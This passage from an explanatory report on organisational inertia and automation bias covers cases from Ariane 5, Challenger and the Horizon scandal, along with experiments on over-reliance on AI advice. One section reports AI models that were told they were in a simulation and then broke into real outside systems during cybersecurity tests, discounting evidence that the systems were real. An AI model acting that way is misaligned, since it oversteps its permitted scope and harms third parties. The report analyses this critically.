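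Beta's response is good evidence that a competent company could see an alternative in 2010. The Polaroid story lacks such evidence. Beta's response is weaker evidence about why Alpha failed to follow. Alpha was also struggling in the United States, and at the end of 2010 a botched computer upgrade stopped it from processing orders in Brazil, so its managers may have had little time for anything else.

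Perini and colleagues interviewed five current or former managers from each company between November 2020 and May 2021. They acknowledge that people may misremember events or rationalise them afterwards, and tried to limit this by questioning people from different departments and periods and by checking press reports. But of Alpha's five, only the former chief executive had worked there before 2012, so the other four could not describe from experience what Alpha's managers knew when Beta began to change course.

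### Airlines before and after deregulation

Statistical studies follow most of an industry rather than picking out famous failures. Kelly and Amburgey (1991), in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, used records on 136 American airlines from 1962 to 1985 to test Hannan and Freeman's theory that older and larger organisations change less, and that changing core features is dangerous. In October 1978, the United States ended a federal board's control over which airlines could enter or leave the market and what they could charge.

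Kelly and Amburgey counted four kinds of strategic change: an airline could go from carrying one product, such as passengers, to carrying several, go from several to one, buy businesses that broadened its activities, or sell such businesses. The records contained 89 of these changes and 62 failures, with takeovers counted as failures.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Airlines change more after deregulation | They made fewer changes of two kinds, buying and selling businesses, with no clear effect on the other two |
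| Older airlines change less | True of two of the four kinds of change |
| Larger airlines change less | True of one |
| Airlines repeat the kinds of change they have made before | True of all four |
| Airlines that have changed more often are likelier to fail | No significant effect of any kind of change |

The first result is hard to interpret because the study could have missed the adaptation that mattered most. Deregulation gave airlines new freedom over fares and entry into markets, and an airline could change all its fares without changing whether it carried freight or owned a hotel. An airline that did not reorganise was therefore not necessarily inert.

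Kelly and Amburgey call the tendency to repeat changes "momentum". On this view, organisations can have a routine for changing, and an organisation that has bought several businesses will find the next purchase easier. Some airlines may instead have always been more inclined to buy businesses, in which case the earlier purchases did not cause the later ones. For products, a few airlines that carried freight irregularly could have produced much of the pattern, since airlines reported what they carried every month. An airline can add a second product twice only if it drops back to one in between, and the airlines that had added products most often were usually also the ones that had dropped them (the correlation was 0.79).

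The study found no link between change and failure, but this is only weak evidence against the theory. Each kind of change happened less than once per airline on average, so the study could have missed a moderate danger. Survivor bias may also have made change look safer than it was, because the records of change began in 1962 and omit any airline that reorganised in the 1950s and collapsed soon afterwards. Kelly and Amburgey warn about this gap, and they also had to leave out 42 airlines for which they lacked figures on size.

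Earlier studies had equally mixed results. Among 389 voluntary organisations and 756 day care centres in Toronto, older organisations changed their core features more often than younger ones, contrary to the prediction that they would change less. Two of the four core changes examined in voluntary organisations were associated with a higher risk of failure, as were three of the eight changes examined in Californian savings and loan associations. The danger of reorganising therefore seems to depend on what an organisation changes, and age is an unreliable sign of inertia.

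### Fertility clinics that chose easier patients

British fertility clinics must publish the percentage of their treatments that lead to a birth, and the public can compare clinics in a league table. Many clinics raised their position by turning away patients with a poor prognosis. Stan and Vermeulen (2013), in *Selection at the Gate*, followed clinics over time and found that turning these patients away eventually left clinics with lower success rates than those that treated harder cases.

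They argue that difficult patients make staff learn. A doctor whose usual treatment fails has to try something else, discuss it with colleagues and write down what worked. Clinics that took more of these patients started with lower success rates but improved faster, while the rates of the selective clinics hardly rose. Vermeulen reports that the two learning curves typically cross after about 100 cases, which an average young clinic handles in about a year. The eventual gap is only a few percentage points and takes several years to become clear.

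If the difference between the curves changes at a steady rate, a clinic that takes difficult patients falls behind for 100 cases and needs another 100 to make up the shortfall in births. A manager would conclude that selection works from the league table after one year, but would conclude the opposite from total births after three years. This closely resembles a competency trap, except that the selective clinics lack experience with a kind of patient rather than with a new procedure.

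The clinics chose which patients to treat, so something else may have caused part of the difference. For example, a clinic with ambitious doctors might both accept difficult patients and improve quickly. Ambition would not easily explain why these clinics began with lower success rates, but their patients' poorer prospects would. The comparison also understates how much these clinics learned, because they overtook the others while still treating patients who were less likely to conceive.

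### Treatments that trials contradicted

Researchers can date when a practice became outdated more firmly in medicine than in business, where people can argue about it for decades. In medicine, they can date the change from a randomised trial that compares a treatment with an alternative, then use prescription or hospital records to see what doctors did next.

Doctors responded quickly to new evidence about hormone therapy for women after menopause. Many had prescribed it partly because they believed it protected the heart. In 1998, a trial of 2,763 women who already had heart disease found no such benefit overall. In July 2002, the Women's Health Initiative, a much larger American research programme, stopped its trial of a combined pill in 16,608 mostly healthy women because the harms, including more breast cancer and strokes, outweighed the benefits.

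Hersh, Stefanick and Stafford (2004), in *National Use of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy*, estimated that American doctors wrote 58 million prescriptions for the therapy in 1995 and 90 million in 1999. The number then held steady until the 2002 trial result. In the first half of 2003, prescriptions for the combined pill used in that trial were 66% lower than a year earlier. Prescriptions for the main oestrogen-only pill, which a separate trial was still testing, fell by 33%.

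The first trial did not settle whether hormone therapy protected women with healthy hearts, so the four years without a decline in prescribing after 1998 may not have been inertia. Not every prescription after 2002 was outdated either, because the therapy also relieves hot flushes.

Doctors responded much less to a 2007 trial called COURAGE. It assigned 2,287 patients with stable coronary disease to intensive drug treatment, either alone or with a procedure to widen their arteries, usually by inserting a stent. The procedure relieved chest pain for a time but did not reduce deaths or heart attacks, which strengthened the case for trying drugs first.

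Borden and colleagues (2011), in *Patterns and Intensity of Medical Therapy in Patients Undergoing Percutaneous Coronary Intervention*, examined the records of 467,211 American patients with stable disease who had the procedure between 2005 and 2009. Before the COURAGE trial, 43.5% were on the recommended drugs when they had the procedure, compared with 44.7% afterwards, so more than half were still having it without first receiving the full drug treatment.

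These figures exclude patients who did not have the procedure. If the trial led doctors not to offer stents to patients who were already doing well on drugs, those patients would not be counted, and the figures could understate the improvement. Even so, a rise of 1.2 percentage points is small after a well-publicised trial.

Several differences could explain why hormone prescriptions fell so much faster, though two cases are too few to tell which ones mattered. A woman who read about the risk of breast cancer could stop taking a pill without anyone's permission, and her doctor lost little income. Cardiologists and hospitals earn money from stents, and a patient with chest pain may want immediate treatment. The hormone trial also found that the treatment was dangerous, whereas COURAGE found that stents lacked a benefit.

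Later studies fairly often contradict established medical practices. Prasad and colleagues (2013), in *A Decade of Reversal*, reviewed ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 articles that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) contradicted the practice and 138 (38%) supported it. Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) identified 396 contradicted practices in some 3,000 randomised trials from three leading journals.

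The 40% figure cannot be applied to medicine as a whole, because researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt and prominent journals may prefer surprising results. Both reviews counted how often trials contradicted a practice, but not how long doctors continued it afterwards. That has to be measured one treatment at a time, and researchers may choose treatments that lasted unusually long.

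### Routines watched from the inside

Prescription counts and company records show whether a practice continued, but not how people altered it. Martha Feldman spent four years observing the student housing department of a large American university, expecting to learn how routines stay stable. In *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change* (2000), she reported that most of the routines kept changing without a crisis or new technology forcing them to.

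Feldman found that people altered a routine when it failed to produce what they intended, when it created new problems or opportunities, and when they thought they could do better. For example, staff used to inspect students' rooms for damage at the end of the year, after the students had left, and parents often paid the bill. The staff wanted students to take responsibility, so they began to inspect the rooms while the students were still there.

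These findings support Feldman and Pentland's view that routines are a source of change, but are weaker evidence that routines keep up with changed conditions. Feldman studied a single department whose staff had clear ideals and considerable freedom. People can also improve a procedure every year without asking whether they still need it.

In *The Persistence of Flexible Organizational Routines*, Howard-Grenville (2005) drew on her work as a participant observer at a high-technology manufacturer, where people adapted a planning routine to suit the situation and their own aims. The routine nevertheless persisted. It was embedded in the company's wider structures and habits, which let people vary it on a given occasion but made it hard for the variations to accumulate into lasting change. Whether someone's departure from the usual way altered the routine also depended partly on that person's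 power.

This routine varied from day to day but changed little from year to year, so it could have looked adaptable to an observer who saw only the daily performances. Polaroid's digital group may have been in a similar position. For more than a decade its engineers were free to develop scanners, sensors and cameras, but they had no authority over how the company made its money.

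## Accident and incident investigations

Accident investigators can often use ships' logs, rocket telemetry and court transcripts to establish what evidence a person had at a particular hour, and compare it with what that person assumed. Company histories seldom record this much detail.

### A cruise ship that lost its satellite signal

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket Island in clear weather, about 17 miles west of its route from Bermuda to Boston. None of the 1,509 people on board was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traced the error to the GPS antenna cable, which separated about an hour after departure and left the ship without a satellite position for roughly 33 hours.

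The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and compass heading and does not correct for wind and current. The autopilot steered by these estimates while the ship drifted sideways at about half a mile an hour. The receiver marked its data as invalid but still labelled them as GPS data. The autopilot's designers had expected a receiver that lost its satellite signal to send blank or frozen positions, so they had not programmed the autopilot to check for the invalid mark.

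An alarm was meant to sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's dead reckoning differed by more than 200 metres. Once the cable came loose, both used the same compass and speed readings, so they had the same error and the difference stayed near zero. The officers' hourly plots didn't reveal the error either, because the officers copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver onto a chart, where the positions matched the route.

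The officers assumed that the position on the screen came from satellites. It stopped coming from satellites at about 13:11 on 9 June, and they had several chances to notice the change.

| Time | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| From 13:11 on 9 June | A one-second chirp, then the small letters "SOL" and "DR" on the GPS receiver | Nobody noticed the letters, though officers read coordinates from the same display |
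| 18:45 on 10 June | A radar echo where the first buoy of the Boston shipping lane should have been, probably from a different buoy near a wreck | The chief officer assumed it was the expected buoy, although glare kept him from seeing it |
| From 20:30 | A yellow light, then high red lights not normally visible from the lane | The second officer acknowledged the lookouts' reports and did nothing |
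| By 21:45 | No sign of the second buoy | The second officer told the master he had seen it |
| After 22:10 | Blue and white water straight ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing |

The ship also had a receiver for Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system, which showed the correct position when the crew checked it after the grounding. A depth alarm might have given up to 40 minutes' warning, but it was still on its harbour setting of zero.

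Earlier GPS failures had been brief, and they were obvious because the map on the radar screen jumped about and the position alarm usually sounded. The officers had little reason to expect a silent failure. The NTSB also suggests that years of reliable service had persuaded them they no longer needed a second source. The autopilot's manual had warned that a navigator might lose interest in monitoring a system that worked perfectly.

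Most of this was what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias, since the officers never consulted the Loran-C properly. The second officer's conduct was closer to the strong kind. He reported the buoy although he knew he had not seen it. He said he did so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and the radar might have missed it.

Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* objects that the NTSB focused on automation and almost excluded basic seamanship. The objection is partly unfair, because the NTSB also criticised the officers for failing to identify buoys and named the second officer's inaction as a cause. But officers without an autopilot also misidentify buoys, and investigators could not repeat the voyage with the autopilot off to see whether the same crew would have done better.

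### A rocket that kept an old function

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traced the failure to software from the earlier Ariane 4. The software ran in two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's movement, and included a function that aligned them before launch.

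On Ariane 4, this function stayed on for the first part of the flight so that engineers could quickly resume a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the function, but it still ran. It converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could not hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large, and the software shut the unit down. The backup unit, running the same program, had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier.

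Two assumptions stopped being true when the designers moved the units to the new rocket. One was that a countdown might need the function after lift-off, and the other was that the number would stay small. The leftover function would have done no harm if the number had stayed small. Organisations tolerate leftovers partly because they can be harmless until something else changes.

The backup protected the rocket only against faults that affect one unit at a time. If each unit has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, both will fail on about one flight in a million, but the second unit adds no protection against a design error they share. The *Royal Majesty*'s position alarm had a similar weakness, because it compared two estimates based on the same readings.

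Engineers knew Ariane 5's flight path, but the specification for the inertial reference units did not include it. According to ESA's announcement of the findings, the simulations also did not account for the alignment function. The inquiry board found that the engineers had thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. That rule is often sensible, but the conditions the software depended on had changed.

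This is a case of organisational inertia rather than automation bias, because no crew member deferred to a machine during the flight. The board recommended switching off the alignment function immediately after lift-off and, according to ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, running no software function during flight unless the rocket needs it.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

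The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one booster rocket, past two rubber seals called O-rings. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the history of these seals to develop the idea of normalisation of deviance.

NASA's original design assumed that hot gas would not damage the O-rings, but engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They looked for the cause and tried to fix the problem. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* gives the example of a heat-resistant putty used as an extra sealant. The shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. People then judged new damage against what they had already accepted rather than against the original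 standard.

All 24 shuttle flights before *Challenger*'s last one returned safely, but this was weak evidence that the seals were safe. If the risk of disaster had been 4% on every flight, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 safe returns in a row.

NASA's experience also came from warmer weather, with the coldest previous launch at 53°F. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reports that 34 people in three places held a teleconference the night before the launch because the forecast was for 22°F. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection. NASA had no evidence from earlier flights of how much damage was safe with seals that cold.

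The engineers' evidence looked weaker than it was. The discussion concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, some of which had taken off in warm weather, so temperature seemed to make little difference. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also counted the flights without damage. O-rings were damaged on all three launches below 61°F, but on only 4 of the 21 warmer ones. If damage were unrelated to temperature, the chance that the three coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 2%. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the results.

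Vaughan concluded that the launch was a mistake rather than misconduct. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her book, describes the account she rejected, in which managers under schedule and budget pressure knowingly overrode the engineers. One objection to Vaughan's view is that managers did not tell their superiors about the dispute, which the commission treated as a serious failure. Vaughan replies that they were following NASA's normal rules about what to report to superiors.

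Another objection is that some engineers never accepted the damage. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned in a memo in July 1985 that the seals could cause a catastrophe. But Thiokol went on approving launches for the next six months, so the organisation may have come to tolerate the problem even though a few engineers were worried. Gradual acceptance explains the final evening less convincingly, since engineers explicitly objected then. The most important factor that evening seems to have been that they had to prove the launch was unsafe and lacked the data to do so.

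Before Vaughan's book, the usual explanation was groupthink, in which a close-knit group suppresses doubts. Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* notes that the objecting engineers worked for an outside firm and that NASA had never lost a crew in flight, both of which fit that theory. But groupthink concerns how a group behaves in a meeting, so it cannot easily explain a tolerance that developed over several years.

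Accepting a departure from a standard can be reasonable, because the standard may be stricter than necessary. The decision is better judged by whether people understand why the departure has done no harm. NASA's engineers had explanations for the O-ring damage, but could not use them to predict how the seals would behave in the cold. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after years of accepting that foam fell off the fuel tank and struck the spacecraft. This second case strengthens the evidence for a pattern at NASA, although investigators looked for it in both cases because a crew had died.

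### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Just as the engineers at NASA had to prove that a launch was unsafe, defendants in criminal trials in England and Wales have had to produce evidence that a computer was wrong. From 1999, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of employees and sub-postmasters, who run local branches, for theft and fraud because its accounting system, Horizon, showed money missing. According to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze), the Post Office relied on a legal presumption that computers work correctly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up the presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. The ministry accepts that faults in Horizon made the evidence false.

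Prosecutors previously had to prove, under section 69 of a 1984 act, that a computer was operating properly before they could use a document it had produced. Parliament repealed the section on the Law Commission's advice, and since 2000 the courts have instead presumed that the computer was operating properly. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, says that the commission based its advice on simple devices for testing drivers' breath.

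The ministry says that software has changed beyond recognition over 25 years, which would mean the presumption was once sound but is now outdated. Mason argues that the commission was already wrong in the 1990s, because computer systems were by then far more complicated than a breath tester. Mason's criticism fits Horizon better, because Horizon was a large networked system from the start and the prosecutions began at about the time the law changed.

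A system can be right nearly all the time and still be poor evidence of theft. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 branches have a dishonest manager in a given year, and that Horizon shows a shortfall at all 50 of them and a false shortfall at 50 honest branches. Its accounts are right for 99.5% of branches, but half the managers with shortfalls are innocent. A court sees only the branches with shortfalls, so the system's overall reliability is little help in judging whether a defendant is guilty.

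Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* describes the threshold for overturning the presumption as low. Once a defendant meets it, the prosecution must prove that the computer was reliable. In practice, the best evidence of faults was in records held by the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon. Sub-postmasters needed those records to show that something was wrong, but they had little basis for demanding them without some sign of a fault.

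The Horizon case involved both automation bias and an outdated or mistaken procedure. Sub-postmasters who doubted the figures still had to declare their accounts to keep trading, and the Post Office held them liable for the shortfalls. Prosecutors could treat the figures as correct without checking the software. Courts had to do the same unless someone produced evidence against the software, so even a magistrate who privately doubted Horizon could end up accepting its figures.

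One sign of faults in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, was the number of seemingly honest people with clean records who reported shortfalls they could not explain. Courts dealt with defendants one at a time, and many sub-postmasters recalled the Post Office telling them that nobody else had the problem. In December 2019, after hundreds of sub-postmasters had sued together, a High Court judge found that errors in Horizon could have caused shortfalls in branch accounts.

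New Law Journal's *Computer evidence under scrutiny* reports the ministry's caveat that the injustices came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. Automation bias does not explain why someone would hide a known fault. The presumption still made concealment easier, because a prosecutor who had to prove that Horizon was reliable would have had more trouble keeping its error records out of court.

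Parliament had not abolished the presumption by the summer of 2026, more than six years after the judgment. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records an attempt in the House of Lords on 10 March. Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment that would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if they were reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. The minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. Parallel Parliament also records that Baroness Kidron called the government's plan a "quick fix" and asked how defendants could make their case without access to the system.

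The main argument against reform is cost, since phone records, camera footage and card payments all come from computers. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) refer to "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer worked. This is a good objection to bringing back section 69 but a weaker one to Chakrabarti's amendment, which would still have let courts admit unchallenged evidence. Lord Arbuthnot pointed out that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and their criminal courts still function.

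At the May meeting, the committee approved draft rules on computer evidence for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. The drafts concern compliance with existing hearsay law and do not abolish the presumption. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly took effect on 5 October and did not change the hearsay rules.

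The first appeal over Capture, an accounting system that some branches used before Horizon, has gone to the Court of Appeal. Lord Beamish told the Lords that the Post Office was opposing it, although the government had agreed to compensate people affected by Capture. He saw this as the old argument that the computer cannot be wrong. The Post Office may have other grounds for opposing the appeal, so its opposition alone does not show that it is making that argument.

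### AI models told they were in a simulation

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

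The immediate cause was a configuration error. If a test environment was connected to the internet from setup, the claim that it was a simulation was false from the start and did not become outdated during the test. The routine of telling models that everything around them is simulated, however, was reasonable while the environments were isolated, and could easily continue after one of them no longer was. Correcting the configuration fixes one environment, while repeatedly checking for a connection, as OpenAI now does for its own training runs, also protects against future mistakes.

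Like the second officer on the *Royal Majesty*, the models had a confident description of their situation and evidence that it was wrong. The models were relying on what people had told them rather than on an automated aid, so this was not automation bias in the usual sense. A mistaken belief does not fully excuse them. If a model thinks there is even a small chance that a system is real, the worst result of stopping is a failed test, while continuing could harm someone outside the test.

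### Normalisation of deviance as a warning about AI

Some writers have applied Vaughan's idea to AI more broadly. The security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025) that companies increasingly treat language models' output as dependable although it is not, and mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison predicted that coding agents were due for a security disaster comparable to the loss of *Challenger*.

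Both writers argue from analogy, and neither measured whether standards have slipped. The analogy is plausible where people give agents more freedom because nothing has gone wrong so far. Anthropic found that experienced users more often let Claude Code act without approval. They may do so for this reason, or because they have learned which tasks are safe. To show normalisation of deviance, a researcher would need a company's original safety standard, a record of departures from it, and evidence that the company accepted them because they had caused no harm. A serious accident would not be enough, since a company can have one while following its standards or the first time it breaks them.

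### How hindsight changes the signs

Investigators know the outcome of the events they study, and this affects how they read the evidence. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them how the events had turned out. Those people judged that outcome more likely than the others did, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

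The NTSB avoided hindsight bias when it assessed a radio call that now seems an obvious warning to the *Royal Majesty*. About two hours before the grounding, a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship at a position about 17 miles from where the *Royal Majesty*'s second officer believed he was. The call conveyed no urgency, came amid a conversation in Portuguese, and gave a position that he had no reason to connect with his own ship. The NTSB considered it reasonable that he did not reply.

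Investigations also leave out voyages that ended safely. The second officer said it was not his practice to check the GPS against the Loran-C, so he had presumably skipped the check on earlier voyages without consequences.

Studying only accidents can make a warning sign look far more reliable than it was. Suppose that one voyage in 1,000 goes badly off course, and that crews see strange lights or miss a buoy on 90% of those voyages but on only 2% of normal ones. Out of 100,000 voyages, 90 off-course ones and 1,998 normal ones will have such a sign. An investigator who studies only the off-course voyages will find a sign in 90% of them. But an officer who sees one at sea has about a 1 in 23 chance of being off course, so he will usually be right to think that the ship is on course. He should still check the Loran-C, because that takes a minute and a grounding can cost millions.

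## Tests of measures against over-reliance on automation

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* could have found their error by checking a second receiver, but their routine did not require it. Researchers have tested several ways to get people to make such checks, including holding them accountable, training them, changing when they see a machine's advice, and telling them more about its reliability.

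A measure can reduce wrong acceptances by making people reject more of everything. Suppose software is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a reviewer accepts 95% of its recommendations, right and wrong alike. On average, the reviewer accepts 9.5 wrong recommendations and rejects 4.5 right ones. If a warning lowers both acceptance rates to 80%, wrong acceptances fall to 8 but wrong rejections rise to 18. The warning would look successful in a trial that counted only wrong acceptances. Most trials also last no more than a few hours, whereas trust in a working system can build up over years.

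### Accountability

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than those who did not.

The result did not fully carry over to professionals. Mosier and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable in a simulator had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots already answer for their flying every day, so an experimenter's instruction may add little. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a summary of parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots, reports that people who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. But feeling accountable may not have caused the checking, since conscientious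 pilots may do both.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a later test, in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but not when they were held accountable. Errors in such a task can include attacking a friend and missing an enemy, so ignoring the aid altogether would not necessarily have helped. However, the students were accountable only during the experiment, and real consequences can encourage deference instead, as with the Canadian judges and lawyers.

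### A second person, and training about the bias

Skitka tested a second crew member as a safeguard by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on the same kind of flight task. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong recommendations. On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong recommendations. Having a second person made no significant difference to either number.

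If two people each miss 31% of events, and their lapses are unrelated, only about 10% of events will be missed by both. The pairs missed far more than that. The co-pilots had to solve arithmetic problems as well as monitor, and either partner may have relied on the other to watch the gauges. A second person adds much less protection when both are busy or both trust the same aid.

Skitka also varied the training. Some students were told that they could verify the aid's recommendations, and others were told that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 among those told they could verify and 3.31 among those told they must. Training did not reduce omission errors, and adding the word "Verify" to each recommendation did not affect either kind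 of error.

The training cut commission errors by about a third, but students still followed more than two in five wrong recommendations. The comparison covered only these two kinds of error, so the trained students may also have rejected more good advice. In a 2001 experiment with professional crews, Mosier, Skitka and others found no effect of training or prompts. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result with students suggests that some kinds of training can reduce the bias, which is compatible with that conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate.

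### Practising with an aid that fails

People may learn more from seeing an aid fail than from being told that it can fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During practice, the aid missed two of ten faults for half the students and caught every fault for the others.

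The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid handled nine faults correctly before missing one. Of those who had only received the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had practised with failures. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second also missed it. The first group had learned about as much from one real failure as the second had from the training. The training is therefore most valuable where the aid's first missed fault could be disastrous.

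The benefit was also narrow. After its two missed alarms, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Practising with missed alarms had made students look at the system more often while the aid was silent, but not check its diagnoses more carefully. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, students who practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when no alarm was showing. Training would apparently need to include a failure of each important function.

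About a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to disprove it.

The students' extra monitoring showed no sign of fading over the nine faults before the first miss, but they had finished training that same day. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that failures influenced people's later behaviour more strongly than trouble-free use did. That is encouraging for this kind of training, but it does not establish how often people would need to repeat it.

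### Changing when people see the advice

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three cognitive forcing designs with 199 participants who chose ingredients to make meals healthier. Some participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation from the start. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a company that picks software by user satisfaction might reject the most effective design.

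*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that measured both kinds of mistake. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from a real AI model that judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer immediately for half the pairs and had to request it for the rest, which they did 27% of the time. Without it, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also missed its correct answers, which were more common. Overall accuracy was about the same either way.

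In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer, but for half the pairs they had to ask for the AI's similarity score for the faces. Those who asked for the score became less likely to follow the AI, even when it was right. People seem to have asked for an answer when they were unsure about the faces, and for a score when they doubted the answer they had.

In the third experiment, 86 people worked without advice, with immediate advice, or with advice that appeared only if their first answer differed from the AI's. They could then change their answer.

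| Mistakes per 100 decisions | Immediate advice | Advice only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | n/a | 1.9 |
| Rejected right advice | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| All mistakes | 7.7 | 6.8 |

Kokje and colleagues conclude from the three experiments that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. The third experiment does not fit that conclusion well. Participants rejected right advice less often when it appeared only after they had disagreed with the AI. Mistakes on pairs that the AI got wrong rose from 2.1 to 2.8 per 100 decisions, including those by participants who had already made the AI's mistake themselves. The usual count leaves these participants out, which is the only reason wrong advice seemed to be accepted less often. The total number of mistakes did not differ significantly.

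Participants in the experiment made good use of their disagreements with the AI. In these cases, the AI was right about 64% of the time. Participants switched to its answer in 59% of the cases where it was right and 16% of those where it was wrong. This raised their accuracy from about 88% to 93.2%, slightly above the AI's own 92.5%. They could not have done this by trusting the AI equally in every case, so they must also have been judging the photographs.

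Requiring an answer before showing the advice helped less in the heart-sound trial, where doctors still gave up correct answers for a failing classifier's wrong ones. None of these experiments ran long enough to show whether people would start entering a hasty first answer just to see the advice.

### Explanations that make checking easier

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested whether an AI's explanations help people catch its mistakes, as designers often hope. Participants judged the tone of reviews or answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

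Vasconcelos and colleagues had more success in five studies with 731 participants in total, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Participants looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation was easy to check, for instance because it marked a route people could follow by eye. A plausible reason for calling a book review positive is harder to check, because the reader still has to judge the whole review.

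In the earlier invoice example, a one-minute check saved time only if the error rate was above 6.25%. If the software highlighted the amount on the scanned page and cut the check to 15 seconds, checking would save time at any error rate above about 1.6%, so the clerk could have reason to check without trusting the software any less.

Most explanations probably do not make checking this much easier. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a 2024 review in which Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant overall effect on the performance of people working with AI.

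### Warnings about AI error

Vicente and Matute tested warnings, which are cheaper than redesigning a system, in three experiments. They used the easy picture-sorting task from their earlier paper, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, in which the pictures supposedly showed tissue from patients. A simulated AI classified 50 of 60 pictures correctly but was always wrong about one type. The researchers then switched it off, and participants classified another 25 pictures alone.

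In the first experiment, 175 students learned either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, tested a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes.

| Experiment and information given | Errors on the AI's weak spot, AI on | Errors on the same type, AI off |
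|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: No accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| 2: General warning | 17% | 14% |
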